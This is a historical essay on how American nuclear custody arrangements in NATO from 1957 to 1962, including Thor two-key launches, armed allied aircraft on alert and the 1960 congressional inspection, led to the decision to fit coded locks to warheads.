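# How permissive action links began: NATO nuclear custody and the 1962 decision to lock American warheads

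## American warheads in allied hands: the law and the practice by 1960

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon inoperable until someone enters the right number. In 1961 and 1962, when the device was new, American officials mostly called it a permissive link.

The United States still relies on coded locks for the bombs it keeps in Europe. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, those bombs are stored in underground vaults on allied air bases, and Americans hold the codes. In 1960, however, some American bombs were loaded on allied aircraft, with allied crews on fifteen minutes' notice, and those bombs had no coded locks.

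President Kennedy ordered locks for all NATO-assigned weapons in June 1962. The arrangement he wanted to fix had developed over about five years. The United States owned the warheads, its allies owned the aircraft and missiles, and an American guard stood between the two. Whether a guard was enough depended on whether one feared a deranged individual, an allied pilot, a rebel colonel, the allied government itself, or an American commander who had decided that the war had already started.

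### Custody inside the United States

Americans first argued about custody among themselves. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body, though the President could transfer any of these functions to the armed services. The services asked for the bombs almost at once. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), officers argued in 1947 and 1948 that they needed instant access, and that the men who would use a weapon in battle had to have handled and repaired it first. Norris Bradbury, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, thought the bombs of the day were too complicated for soldiers to look after.

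The AEC kept custody of the bombs at first, then lost it in stages. Its own chronology of the changes is attached to the *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961), a note between two of Kennedy's White House staff. Non-nuclear parts went to bases in Britain in August 1950. In April 1951 President Truman authorized a transfer that the AEC's chairman thought ended civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve. President Eisenhower added nuclear components in June 1953, and his directives for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left the AEC with less than 10 percent of the stockpile. By the Department of Defense's count, the stockpile had meanwhile grown from 56 weapons in 1948 to 12,305 in 1959. In *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) write that the government first defended civilian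 custody rigidly and then relaxed it "with surprising speed".

An earlier compromise over custody looks much like what came later in Europe. In 1955 Eisenhower told the AEC to keep custody of certain dispersed weapons, those already moved out of central storage to the forces that would use them. From June 1956 military officers could serve as the AEC's "custodians", so the military held the weapons while the AEC formally kept custody. James Ramey, executive director of the congressional committee that oversaw both agencies, wrote in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* (1960) that "fictions" about custody had developed between the AEC and the Defense Department. He asked whether the same fictions now covered weapons held for foreign countries.

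A March 1960 memorandum set out how the few weapons still in AEC hands would be transferred in an emergency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, or someone above them, would issue an order containing a code word that the AEC and the Defense Department had agreed on beforehand. Each AEC custodian would then hand over everything he held. Custody transfers therefore already depended on a secret code, but a person checked it rather than a device in the weapon.

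### What the Atomic Energy Act allowed

Custody abroad raised a legal problem that custody at home did not, because US law barred foreign governments from possessing atomic weapons. Section 92 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which replaced the 1946 Act, prohibits any "person" from transferring, receiving, acquiring or possessing an atomic weapon, and the Act defines "person" to include foreign governments and their agents. Its definition of "atomic weapon" excludes the means of transporting or propelling the device where that is a separable part. This exclusion made the later NATO arrangements possible, because an ally could own a bomber or a missile without its warhead and not own an atomic weapon under the Act.

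In July 1958 the US Congress passed *Public Law 85-479*, which amended the Act to let the United States share more with its allies. The Defense Department could now give an ally, or NATO as a body, secret weapons data for defense planning and training, judging enemy capabilities, and building delivery systems that would fit American warheads. The President could also authorize the transfer of some hardware. Non-nuclear parts of weapons *systems* could go to an ally if they would not contribute significantly to its ability to design or build a weapon. Non-nuclear parts of the weapons themselves, and nuclear material for making weapons, could go only to a country that had already made "substantial progress" on its own, which in practice meant Britain. Every such agreement had to go before Congress for sixty days (thirty in the first year), and the two houses could block it by a joint vote.

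The ban on possession stayed. The amendments opened no way to give an ally a finished weapon, or the finished nuclear component of one.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was responsible for these rules in Congress. It had nine senators and nine representatives and, unusually for a joint committee, could act on legislation. Since 1954 the Defense Department, like the AEC, had been required to keep it "fully and currently informed". During the 1958 debates, committee members had assured colleagues that no finished weapon would go abroad, relying on Defense Department witnesses who said the nuclear components would be kept apart from the aircraft or missile. Ramey called the duty to honor such assurances "keeping faith" with Congress. Senator Clinton Anderson chaired the committee in 1960, and Representative Chet Holifield led its inspection of NATO bases at the end of that year.

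The legal question then depended on the meaning of a few words. The Act's list of definitions includes neither "transfer" nor "possess". A legal memorandum of January 1960 in Ramey's files used a dictionary definition, under which transferring a thing means moving it from one place or person to another and passing on possession or control with it. The word "custody" does not appear in the Act. The Department of Defense history attributes its first use to John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, when he offered warheads to NATO in December 1957, although it also records the Joint Chiefs using the word a month earlier. NATO's military headquarters in Europe later defined custody as enough American control that it would take "an act of force" to get at a weapon, or at secrets about it, without authorization, but nobody specified how much force.

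The State and Defense Departments took the law to require American custody of the warheads, which they distinguished from possession, as Ramey explained to Anderson and Holifield in June 1960. On their reading, an allied force could operate a missile with an American warhead already mounted, provided that Americans kept some control over the firing. Anderson thought the law required the weapon to remain exclusively in American hands until war broke out. His is the more natural reading of a statute that bans possession and never mentions custody, but the executive's reading had the advantage that the alliance already relied on it. When the Soviet government complained in March 1960 about American weapons policy in Europe, Washington replied that custody of the warheads remained exclusively American, as domestic law required.

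### The NATO stockpile

The heads of government of NATO's fifteen members met in Paris in December 1957, a few weeks after the first Soviet satellites. Their *Declaration* announced stocks of nuclear warheads "readily available for the defence of the Alliance in case of need". It also promised intermediate-range ballistic missiles to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's top commander there. The placement of the warheads and missiles would require agreement with each country concerned. SACEUR was always an American, at this time General Lauris Norstad, and he also commanded the American forces in Europe. The same officer would therefore request the warheads for NATO and release them for the United States.

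Dulles told the National Security Council beforehand that the French had first proposed the plan at a meeting in Bonn, according to the *Report by the Secretary of State on the NATO Meeting*. The plan was a response both to Soviet missiles and to NATO's failure to meet its targets for conventional troops, a shortfall that American policy since 1954 had been to make up with nuclear weapons. Several European countries also seemed close to building their own bombs in these years, according to *Nuclearizing NATO, 1957–1959* (1994). A stockpile under American guard offered them warheads in wartime and gave them less reason to build their own.

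The Joint Chiefs had already decided that Americans would hold the warheads and carry out the technical checks, while the host country would build the storage sites, protect them from outside and house the American detachment. The Department of Defense history lists the documents this required. An agreement for cooperation covered secret data and went before Congress. A stockpile agreement between the two governments covered the warheads. A technical arrangement, for example between the two air forces, covered daily procedure. The President also had to approve the dispersal of the weapons, and Eisenhower signed each authorization personally, with the numbers kept on a separate sheet.

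The stockpile agreements were the obvious place to define American control, but officials conceded in a State Department paper of 28 February 1961 that they "neither expressly define nor imply" how it would work. They cited the West German agreement, under which custody of any American-supplied weapons "will be the responsibility of the United States", with personnel assigned there for the purpose. The provision on release was equally vague. Once "appropriate authority" had released the weapons, the forces would use them under procedures that SACEUR laid down.

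The diplomats left the method of custody out of the agreements because this kept the United States free to lock the warheads in a bunker or do anything else the law permitted. The State Department therefore did not ask the Pentagon for details before concluding an agreement. As a result, the department could not say what it had agreed to. In the summer of 1960 it tried to send someone to look at typical sites, but Norstad objected, and the person it sent got no farther than Paris. The department did not receive copies of the technical arrangements until 30 January 1961, more than three years after the Paris meeting. Its officials observed that theirs was "the one fully civilian agency left in the picture".

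At least at first, the West German and Italian governments accepted American nuclear weapons without asking when or how anyone might use them, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, a collection of declassified records.

### From the igloo to the runway

In peacetime, an American detachment normally held the warheads in igloos, earth-covered bunkers inside a storage site, away from the aircraft or missiles that would carry them. Anyone who wanted to use a warhead without permission had to get past the guards, move it, attach it and arm it. But the rules created a weakness by making the host country responsible for protecting the site against enemy troops, saboteurs and paramilitary bands. The Americans inside therefore depended for their safety on the same forces they were supposed to keep away from the warheads.

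The next step was mating, or attaching the warhead to the aircraft or missile that would deliver it. For slower weapons such as the Honest John and Corporal missiles, this happened only in a heightened state of alert and on the specific authority of the American commander. After mating, the warhead and launcher were no longer separated by distance or by the hours needed to bring them together, but the weapon was still unusable. According to the Department of Defense history, the American custodian kept back one essential piece. In older designs this was the capsule of nuclear material. In newer ones, which had the nuclear material sealed inside, it was an arming plug without which the warhead could not detonate. He would insert the piece only after receiving and authenticating an order to fire.

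Some weapons had to be ready before an alert. The Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile, was useless unless a few were kept on their launchers at all times with their warheads attached. For these missiles, the custodians kept the arming plug, the igniters for the rocket motor and control of the firing console, which made unauthorized firing difficult.

The custodian did not hold back a vital part of the Thor and Jupiter ballistic missiles, because the Defense Department thought that removing one would take too much time and might make the system less safe. The safeguards remaining at the last moment were the agreement between the two governments and an American officer's control of the launch.

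Quick reaction alert, which kept a few armed planes ready to leave within minutes, brought the same problem to aircraft. Norstad decided on it for NATO's strike forces in January 1960, and the procedures took effect that July. For those allies he thought capable, each squadron of F-84F or F-100 fighter-bombers kept two aircraft ready to go in fifteen minutes, with complete American weapons aboard. Norstad required an American custodian to keep the weapons "under his control" until SACEUR released them, and no armed plane was to fly before then. But the weapons were no longer stored separately behind a bunker door, as they were in an igloo, and no longer had to be loaded before takeoff. An allied pilot could now sit in an allied aircraft with the bomb attached while the custodian was on the tarmac.

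The American custodian could do nothing once the aircraft had taken off. At a February 1960 hearing on a plan to arm British interceptors, Holifield was prepared to accept that a custodian beside a parked aircraft was nearly as good as a soldier guarding a storage igloo. But he said he had no doubt that this was no longer true "after the wheels are up".

The Defense Department held that properly trained allied forces should be about as ready as American ones, since a warhead would be useless if it arrived after the airfield had been destroyed. It set no minimum standards for custody on quick reaction alert and let the commands propose their own arrangements. When the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense reviewed a proposal, they required the American custodian to keep back an essential part wherever possible without "gross violation of the principle of military readiness". The exception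 covered the weapons closest to firing, so custodians had the least physical control over the weapons that could be launched most quickly without authorization.

By the middle of 1960, there were three views of when the United States lost the custody of its warheads that the law required. Anderson put the moment at mating. He held that a warhead on an allied aircraft was in joint possession, and that if the executive wanted this, it should ask Congress to change section 92. Holifield put the moment at takeoff. The State and Defense Departments held that American custody survived both, because misusing a warhead would still require an act of force and the breach of an international agreement. In May Anderson wrote to the Secretary of State about the "fictions" in these arrangements, and in June Ramey drafted an amendment. It would have allowed joint possession with Britain, or with a mixed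 force drawn from several NATO countries, but not with any single country on the Continent. Ramey worried that a host government might be overthrown, and that "trigger happy" militarists might take over a missile base and start a war.

### Accident, theft and unauthorized use

A weapon could go wrong in several ways that called for different remedies, though people in these disputes often spoke of "control" as a single problem. An accident is an unintended detonation or launch, caused by a crash, a fire or a faulty circuit, and the remedy is mostly in the weapon's design. Theft, or seizure if a whole unit does it, is taking a weapon without the right to it, whether or not the taker can make it work. Guards and fences protect against theft and seizure, and the "act of force" test of custody measures little beyond that protection.

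Unauthorized use is the firing or release of a weapon without an order from the authority entitled to give one. It need not involve theft, since the pilot on alert already had the bomb under orders. Analysts were pairing this danger with accidents by October 1958, as in Fred Iklé's RAND Corporation study *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* gives that date for the study. The weapons were in Europe for authorized use, and every safeguard against the other three cases could slow it down.

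A coded lock reduces some of these dangers more than others. In July 1961 John Pender, a State Department lawyer, reviewed a Pentagon proposal for locking devices. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, an OpEdNews reprint of National Security Archive commentary, quotes his objection that the devices could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon and so might not settle the custody dispute with the Joint Committee, though they would probably remove "the primary motive for seizure". According to the Pentagon paper, the simpler of its two devices, a mechanical one, could prevent unauthorized use but not keep field commanders from using the weapons too early; a lock helps against that only if someone other than the commander holds the code.

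## Thor missiles and Genie rockets in Britain, 1959–60

In 1959 Britain was the only American ally with its own nuclear weapons, and Congress trusted it more than any other ally with American ones. Yet the first open dispute over shared possession concerned British forces, because the Pentagon wanted to mount American warheads on British aircraft in peacetime.

### Arming British fighters before a war

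The Genie was a nuclear-armed rocket for fighters to fire at enemy bombers. In a letter of 17 June, the Department of Defense (1959) asked the State Department to open negotiations for putting Genies on Royal Air Force (RAF) Lightning interceptors. Air defense had to be ready at all times, so the rockets would stay on the aircraft throughout an alert. American personnel would keep them under "surveillance" until the order to take off.

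A Lightning armed with Genie rockets could take off in two situations. In a strategic alert, the British would declare a state of readiness on criteria at least as strict as the American ones, and Norstad, as commander of American forces in Europe, or someone above him would confirm it. In a tactical alert, the British would identify a particular target as hostile, and Norstad or a senior American air commander would confirm that. Pilots could fire a Genie only at a target confirmed this way. Americans would have a say in both takeoff and firing, but only through orders, because no American would be in the cockpit.

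The Pentagon recognized that a British pilot might have to fire before the President had lawfully transferred the weapon to Britain. It proposed "the concept of control without physical custody", together with an advance authorization from the President for the RAF to fire American weapons in Britain's defense. The two governments would keep the agreement secret, partly so that other allies would not learn how much Washington was granting the British, and partly to avoid protests from the Labour left and the Conservative right.

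The State Department's legal adviser defended the plan in a letter to Senator Anderson on 12 January 1960. The Pentagon's general counsel had already sent the Joint Committee his own opinion. The lawyers argued that section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act did not apply because no transfer would take place. They also argued that any transfer would happen only in the face of hostilities, when the President could order it on his constitutional authority as commander in chief.

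A January 1960 legal memorandum in Ramey's files contains the committee's reply to both arguments. A Genie's nuclear and non-nuclear parts could not be separated, so an aircraft carrying the rocket was carrying a complete weapon. Under the plan, custody would "revert" to the United States if the aircraft landed without firing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States had never given up custody. The Pentagon had not yet worked out how Americans would keep custody of a rocket even while the British aircraft carrying it was on the ground.

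On the President's powers, the committee's lawyer cited the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson had written in that case that a President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The 1958 amendments already allowed the British to get the Genie lawfully by building it themselves from American designs and materials. Also, the war powers would begin with hostilities, whereas ground crews would arm the Lightnings in peacetime. This last point is the hardest to answer, because the plan was meant to have the rockets in place before anyone knew that a war was coming. The lawyer still did not think it "an open and shut case either way". He suggested that Congress could pass a resolution or amend the Act, or that the United States could station its own fighters in Britain.

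### The hearing and the news conference

Livingston Merchant, an Under Secretary of State, argued for the Genie plan before the committee in closed session on 2 February 1960. He stressed that the RAF was responsible for the air defense of all of Britain, including American bases, and he blurred the distinction between actual war and readiness for a surprise attack. The members insisted on that distinction, as they had promised the House in 1958, and wanted the administration to ask for an amendment if it wanted joint possession. The administration set the plan aside because of their opposition.

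The next morning, a New York newspaper carried a well-informed story about the closed session. At about 10:30, Eisenhower met the press, and May Craig of the Portland *Press Herald* asked whether he wanted to give allies atomic information "or even actual custody of atomic weapons". According to the White House (1960) transcript, he replied that giving away the bombs "cannot be done under existing law". But he also thought the United States should arm its allies in ways that strengthened the common defense. He found it hard to understand "why we don't do something with our allies" once the Soviets had a piece of know-how.

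In a statement that afternoon, Anderson recalled the assurances of 1958 and wrote that the committee had "a right to assume" that any sharing program would stay within the law, unless the President asked Congress to change it. Eisenhower did not ask, and in December 1960 the State Department told the committee that a law on joint possession would be undesirable because it would limit American freedom of action. Eisenhower's remarks also drew a personal protest from Khrushchev, who wrote in *Letter From Khrushchev to Eisenhower* that he could not overlook them or the world's reaction to them.

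More stories followed that seemed to come from inside the administration. A Baltimore paper reported that officials believed the law should change, because keeping warheads in purely American hands could waste time in an attack. Reporters then toured a Thor missile base in England and published photographs of its two-key launch system, which the Pentagon still classified as secret. Ramey suspected a deliberate campaign to make the system popular, but he was a party to the dispute, and his source for the leaks was "the grapevine".

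### Two keys for the Thor missiles

Unlike the Genies, the Thors were already in Britain. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes sixty of them, each with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. RAF crews operated the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads. The two governments had agreed in February 1958 that any launch would be "a matter for joint decision", so orders would come down two chains of command, one from the US Strategic Air Command and one from the Air Ministry in London.

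The keys gave each government a physical veto. The RAF officer's key started the launch sequence, and the American officer's key armed the warhead. The officers were to turn their keys at the end of a countdown of about fifteen minutes, after the crew had raised and fueled the missile and received authenticated launch codes. In August 1960 Time magazine described the pictures that had startled newspaper readers in London and Paris. They showed an American major with the keys hanging from his neck, and the switch the keys fitted, marked "War" and "Peace".

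A year earlier, the RAF had not known how this would work. Swihart's *Operational Status of THORS* (1959) records a Pentagon briefing that May at which British officers wanted to know "who literally does what to what" with the warheads. They had not been able to rehearse with dummy warheads. Both sides agreed that the British could not yet launch a missile without American help, so at that stage their inexperience was probably a better safeguard than the keys.

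The original plan was to store the warheads apart from the missiles, where American custody would have been beyond dispute. But preparing a Thor would then have taken 57 hours if its warhead was at Lakenheath air base, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main Thor bases. With the warhead already fitted, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy attack, and Senator Stuart Symington threatened to complain to Congress about the delay. In May 1960 officials decided to fit the warheads.

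In his letter about "fictions" that month, Anderson told Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, that he could not see how such a warhead was in exclusive American custody "when the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". The British held the other key, so they could claim exclusive custody too. This argument refutes the claim of exclusive custody, but it does not show that the arrangement was dangerous. In September the Defense Department informed the committee by letter of what the State Department later called "a significant change in procedures at the Thor sites". The change may have been the fitting of the warheads, although Anderson had known about that in May. The State Department did not receive its copy until the following January.

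As long as each key stayed with its own officer, no one person could fire an armed Thor. But in 1959 a visiting congressman found a British officer holding both keys, and then found the Defense Department "indifferent" to this, according to Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), cited in Betts's *Nervous Allies and Trump* (2025). In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another RAF officer told Twigge and Scott that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system.

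Engineers could repair a faulty keyway, but a key would still work for whoever held it. Only one American took part in a launch, on a base full of RAF men. A British crew willing to use force might have taken his key, while he had almost no chance of launching against their will. Twigge and Scott think it "virtually inconceivable" that anyone could have overridden the British veto, but "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis, though they find no suggestion that any crew considered it. The two keys therefore protected Britain from a rash American officer better than they protected the United States from a rash British crew, or from a British government that ordered its crews to launch without American consent. They gave neither country any protection if the British and American officers agreed to launch without authorization.

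Ramey favored a mixed NATO force for the Continent, which was meant to keep officers staging a coup from getting the American key. A coded lock, which the Thors never received, addresses the same danger by allowing the code to be kept away from the base.

### A visit that stopped in Paris

Merchant had defended American custody before Congress at a time when, according to John Millar, nobody in the State Department knew the arrangements at any given site. Millar was the official under Merchant who handled the NATO stockpiles, and in June 1960 Merchant arranged for him to visit the sites. The State Department's *John Millar's Trip to Visit NATO Atomic Stockpile Sites* (1960) records the quarrel that followed.

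Merchant asked the Pentagon for help on 20 June. Two days later the Pentagon cabled the American command in Europe that Millar wanted to familiarize himself with some typical installations. Millar was franker in a letter to a colleague at the command. He wrote that the department had to take some responsibility for seeing that the provisions of the law "are being met", and that the subject was "extremely delicate, particularly with Defense". Norstad's headquarters received a copy on 30 June, the day Millar left Washington. Norstad objected, and on 6 July the department gave way.

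Merchant had written that there was "no substitute" for seeing the sites at first hand. Raymond Thurston, a diplomat posted to Norstad's headquarters, explained to him the objection to a civilian visit. The American detachments were inside allied military areas, so allied officers would notice a visiting civilian and wonder what he was doing there. Norstad was willing to let Millar see storage sites that served American forces. Thurston also warned that a department that inspected the sites would have to answer the Joint Committee's detailed questions about them, and that only the military could know from day to day what was happening there.

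Merchant and his staff insisted that they had never meant to police Norstad. But Merchant had also written that the department must be able to judge for itself whether the arrangements were appropriate and legal. That amounted to an inspection, and Norstad had understood that this was the purpose of the trip.

The two departments then planned a joint tour. In February 1961 General Loper of the Defense Department suggested reconsidering the tour as well, arguing that custody abroad was a matter for the military commanders. State Department officials disagreed, writing that once a warhead was on its missile or aircraft, it was "virtually impossible" to judge an arrangement "without seeing the actual setup". They wanted the President to give their department formal responsibility for civilian control. By then members of the Joint Committee had visited the sites.

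### Did Eisenhower want loose custody?

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that Eisenhower tolerated loose American custody as a matter of policy, because he wanted the allies to have the weapons. Betts follows him. On their account, Eisenhower expected the Europeans to take over the main burden of their own defense and meant to give them de facto control of nuclear weapons, leaving the United States with "titular possession only".

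Eisenhower's remarks of February 1960 fit this account, as does the State Department's *Editorial Note* on nuclear sharing, which records that he pressed officials for decisions that year because he hoped to have a policy and a program before he left office. The Pentagon's indifference to a British officer holding both keys is also easier to understand if the President did not much mind either.

Other evidence suggests that the aim was not to let the British decide. The Genie plan called for American confirmation before takeoff and again before firing, which would otherwise have been pointless. Eisenhower also knew the argument for keeping weapons out of the hands of those who would fire them. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he recalled that civilian custody had been adopted because of the danger that "some military man, acting without civil restraint",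 might start a war. Thurston wrote that few senior Americans believed as firmly as Norstad in the laws and policies that held back independent national forces, but he was defending Norstad to an annoyed department, so his claim deserves somewhat less weight.

The demand for speed is also a simpler explanation for much of the loose custody, as with the Thor warheads. Betts himself attributes the armed allied aircraft on alert to "purely operational concerns" and finds no indication that they eased European strategists' doubts about American promises. If Eisenhower meant loose custody to reassure the allies, they had to know about it. The French evidently did not believe the existing system gave them control, since they refused to have American nuclear weapons on their soil unless they had primary control of them.

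Eisenhower wanted to share more with the allies, and this probably made his administration slower to tighten custody. But he never chose a weaker safeguard in these episodes when a stronger one would have been just as quick. Without such a case, it is hard to tell a policy of loose custody from a policy of readiness.

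## The 1960 congressional inspection and the aircraft on alert

By the autumn of 1960, officials and legislators in Washington had argued for most of a year about American custody in Europe, but almost none of the civilians among them had seen it in practice. Norstad had kept a State Department official away from the bases. He could not as easily turn away the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the Defense Department was legally required to keep informed, and that fall the committee sent five of its members.

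### Fifteen installations in eight countries

Chet Holifield of California led the group, an ad hoc subcommittee that toured Europe in November and December. He and Representative Wayne Aspinall of Colorado were Democrats. Senator Wallace Bennett of Utah and Representatives Craig Hosmer of California and Jack Westland of Washington were Republicans, so most of the group belonged to the party of President Eisenhower, whose arrangements they were inspecting. According to a State Department appraisal, they visited 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey.

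Harold Agnew, a 39-year-old physicist from Los Alamos, went along as a consultant. At 21 he had worked on the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, and in 1945 he flew to Hiroshima in the instrument plane that accompanied the bomber, according to *Harold Agnew*, a Los Alamos laboratory profile (Bartman, 2026). The committee had asked him and a second consultant, the Livermore physicist John Foster, to look into electronic devices for controlling the weapons. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission and one of the agency's staff also made the trip.

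At a closed hearing in September 1962, Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to succeed Norstad, what the 1960 inspection had found. He said the Americans had technical custody, as the Atomic Energy Act required, but "very little real custody" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He added that friendly nations had custody for all practical purposes and that the American share was "just a token".

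Holifield feared espionage and sabotage where a government was unstable or Communists had infiltrated it. He also mentioned seizure of the weapons and "a Colonel's Revolt". Gunmen had put bullets through General de Gaulle's car a few weeks before the hearing, and Holifield cited this as a reminder of how quickly a friendly government might change. He did not mention an American commander acting without orders.

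The members also learned that the American custodians at one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to talk to Norstad's headquarters in Paris. Custody depended on an American officer releasing a weapon only when SACEUR told him to, and at that base the order might have had to come over a public line.

### A bomb, four pilots and a guard

Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee had been particularly concerned about the weapons on allied aircraft on quick reaction alert. The practice was only a few months old. According to the Department of Defense history, a proposal to arm allied F-84s and F-100s was still before the Joint Chiefs in mid-1960. Like most such arrangements, it went ahead on the authority of the Joint Chiefs or Norstad, without the specific approval of the Secretary of Defense. In a period of tension, Norstad could also authorize a temporary increase in the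 number of bombs on aircraft.

Agnew remembered the bomb as the Mark 7. According to Shaw Air Force Base, it weighed 1,680 pounds, compared with about 10,000 for the bombs of the late 1940s, and was a tight fit under an F-84. The lower fin had to stay retracted until the plane was flying. The bomb hung outside the aircraft, where a visitor could see it.

Agnew's fullest account in his own words of what he saw is testimony he gave 45 years later. In *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (Palevsky 2007), he recalled that the allies had American bombs on planes that could leave in five minutes for preplanned targets. The Belgians had them, and so did the Germans, and "that's where I got upset". He said one American soldier with a rifle was guarding four planes on what he called, in a slip, "the enemy base".

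The soldier was eighteen or nineteen. When Agnew asked what he was supposed to do, he said he was guarding the weapon. Agnew then asked whether he would shoot if the four pilots came out, got into their planes and started "to do something". Agnew did not tell Palevsky what the soldier replied. He said only that the arrangement was obviously ridiculous, and that he went home and wrote a long report proposing an electronic lock.

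Three other versions of the story differ from this one. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) describes the one Agnew told in *Always/Never*, a documentary that Sandia completed in 2010. In that version, the planes had iron crosses on them, which makes them West German. The guard was unsure what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission, and Agnew advised him to "shoot at those things and don't worry about it", meaning the bombs.

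In another version, the plane is German or Turkish and the pilot is already in the cockpit. The guard says he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb instead. This version comes from a written account that Jeffrey Lewis quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos*, having just heard Agnew tell the story at a conference. The account includes the caveat that "the exact details are hazy". Bartman's profile also describes a lone soldier with a rifle but names no country and includes no conversation. It places the episode in Agnew's time in Europe as a NATO science adviser, from 1961 to 1964.

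Documents from the period settle some of these differences. Agnew told Palevsky that the tour happened in "like '58, '59, '60", but Norstad's alert procedures for allied aircraft took effect only in July 1960, which rules out the first two years. Bartman's dates are too late, because Holifield remembered that Agnew proposed the electronic device in connection with the 1960 tour, before moving to Paris. This leaves November or December 1960 as the date of the tour.

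The country was probably West Germany, which Agnew named in 2005 and implied in the film, but the tour also reached Turkey, and he may have merged scenes from two bases. The aircraft is listed in Palevsky's transcript as an "F-47-F", which matches no jet of the time. Agnew probably meant the F-84F, because Norstad had authorized the alert for F-84Fs and F-100s. Agnew also spoke of five minutes' notice, but the correct figure is fifteen according to the Department of Defense history. Fifteen minutes fits pilots waiting in a nearby building better than a pilot strapped into his seat.

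Agnew's account of a lone guard is plausible. *General Norstad's Visit to [Volkel Air Force Base, The Netherlands]* (Williams, 1961), a set of notes taken by an aide, lists 5 officers and 46 airmen in the American custodial unit at Volkel, a Dutch alert base. Those 51 people had to cover every shift in both the storage area and the alert area. A second part of the notes, which may concern a different base, describes a single sentry guarding a marked area around the aircraft. Agnew could have met one teenager beside the planes while the rest of a detachment was elsewhere on the base.

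The advice to shoot the bomb is the least certain part of Agnew's story. It appears in two of the four versions, and the guard's answer changes between them. Agnew may have shortened the story for Palevsky. The advice was less reckless than it sounds, because a nuclear explosion requires the charges around the core to fire together, and a bullet was more likely to wreck the bomb than to cause such an explosion. The documents support the scene Agnew described, but he is the only source for the dialogue. In 1962 Holifield credited Agnew with the idea of the device and complained about the planes on the runway, but he did not mention such a conversation.

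### Taking off, arming and detonating

Burr writes that the German pilots had "virtual control" over the bombs. Unilateral use in the full sense would mean that an allied pilot could take off with a bomb, arm it and make it explode over a target, with no American ordering, helping or consenting at any point. The evidence that a pilot could take off with a bomb this way is much better than the evidence that he could arm and explode it.

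An allied pilot could very probably have taken off before release. The bomb was already on his plane, the plane was ready to start, and Norstad's rule against doing so was an instruction that a pilot could ignore. Williams records heavy metal gates, set in concrete, at the entrance to one alert area, but does not say whether they would have stopped an aircraft. The only other obstacle was the American guards, who would have had a minute or two to decide whether to fire on allied officers. If the pilot was acting on orders from his own government, the other armed men on the base would have been on his side. No record from these years mentions anyone trying it.

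It is less clear whether he could have armed the bomb. The squadron commander at Volkel told Norstad in March 1961 that until someone took a particular step, the bomb was not armed and could not be released from the aircraft. Censors have removed the description of that step, so the notes do not show whether an American had to perform it. They have also removed the number of people needed to arm a weapon. The American commander at the base described an envelope in a plastic wrapper that would show any attempt to open it. Each duty officer handed it to the next, and it never left the alert area. The envelope may have held the means of checking that an order was genuine, but its contents are also censored.

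The Pentagon's general rule suggests that an American had to take some step before the weapons could be used. Custodians were supposed to withhold an essential part of the weapon wherever readiness allowed, and fifteen minutes is long enough to insert an arming plug. But the Defense Department exempted the Thor and Jupiter missiles and at least one other system, whose name a censor has deleted. That system could be the alert aircraft. The subcommittee wrote that the planes carried "complete" nuclear weapons.

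Any step that required an American must have come before takeoff, because the F-84F has one seat and a pilot flying on proper orders had to be able to finish his mission alone. If a custodian had done his part, or been forced to, the pilot would have needed no further American help.

The evidence on detonation is indirect. The subcommittee found that allied fighter-bomber units were the only ones it had seen that needed a formal agreement to share secret weapons data to become operational, and that they needed it only for the last two weeks of training. Presumably the pilots learned to operate the bomb in those two weeks, so lack of knowledge would not have prevented misuse for long. The subcommittee also asked for new ways of arming and disarming the weapons to prevent misuse, which suggests that its consultants, who were bomb designers, did not think the existing ways were enough. But nothing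 released from these years shows that an allied pilot could have produced a nuclear explosion without an American first doing something to the bomb.

A pilot could therefore have left with the weapon "unilaterally", but it is unproven that he could have used it that way. Holifield's complaint applied in both cases, because he was concerned with who possessed the bomb, and a pilot in the air with an unarmed bomb possessed it. A government that seized a bomb would also have had days or weeks to work on it, while a rogue pilot had only the length of his flight.

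### The report to Kennedy

The subcommittee's report went to President Kennedy in February 1961, a few weeks after he took office, and Lemnitzer, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, received a copy. The Department of Defense history reprints long extracts, with the names of countries and some weapons deleted, and the State Department's appraisal summarizes the rest. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reviewed the findings in two closed sessions, which library catalogues list as *U.S. and NATO Nuclear Weapon Arrangements* (1961).

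Several of the subcommittee's practical recommendations assumed that the host country's forces might fail the Americans or turn on them. It wanted at least two American guards to travel with every weapon in transit, whatever escort the host provided. It wanted the custodians to have their own vehicles for evacuating warheads in an emergency and their own means of destroying the warheads. The subcommittee also objected to the Jupiter missile sites in Italy and Turkey, which it considered too easy to sabotage, and it thought the Turkish sites were politically insecure.

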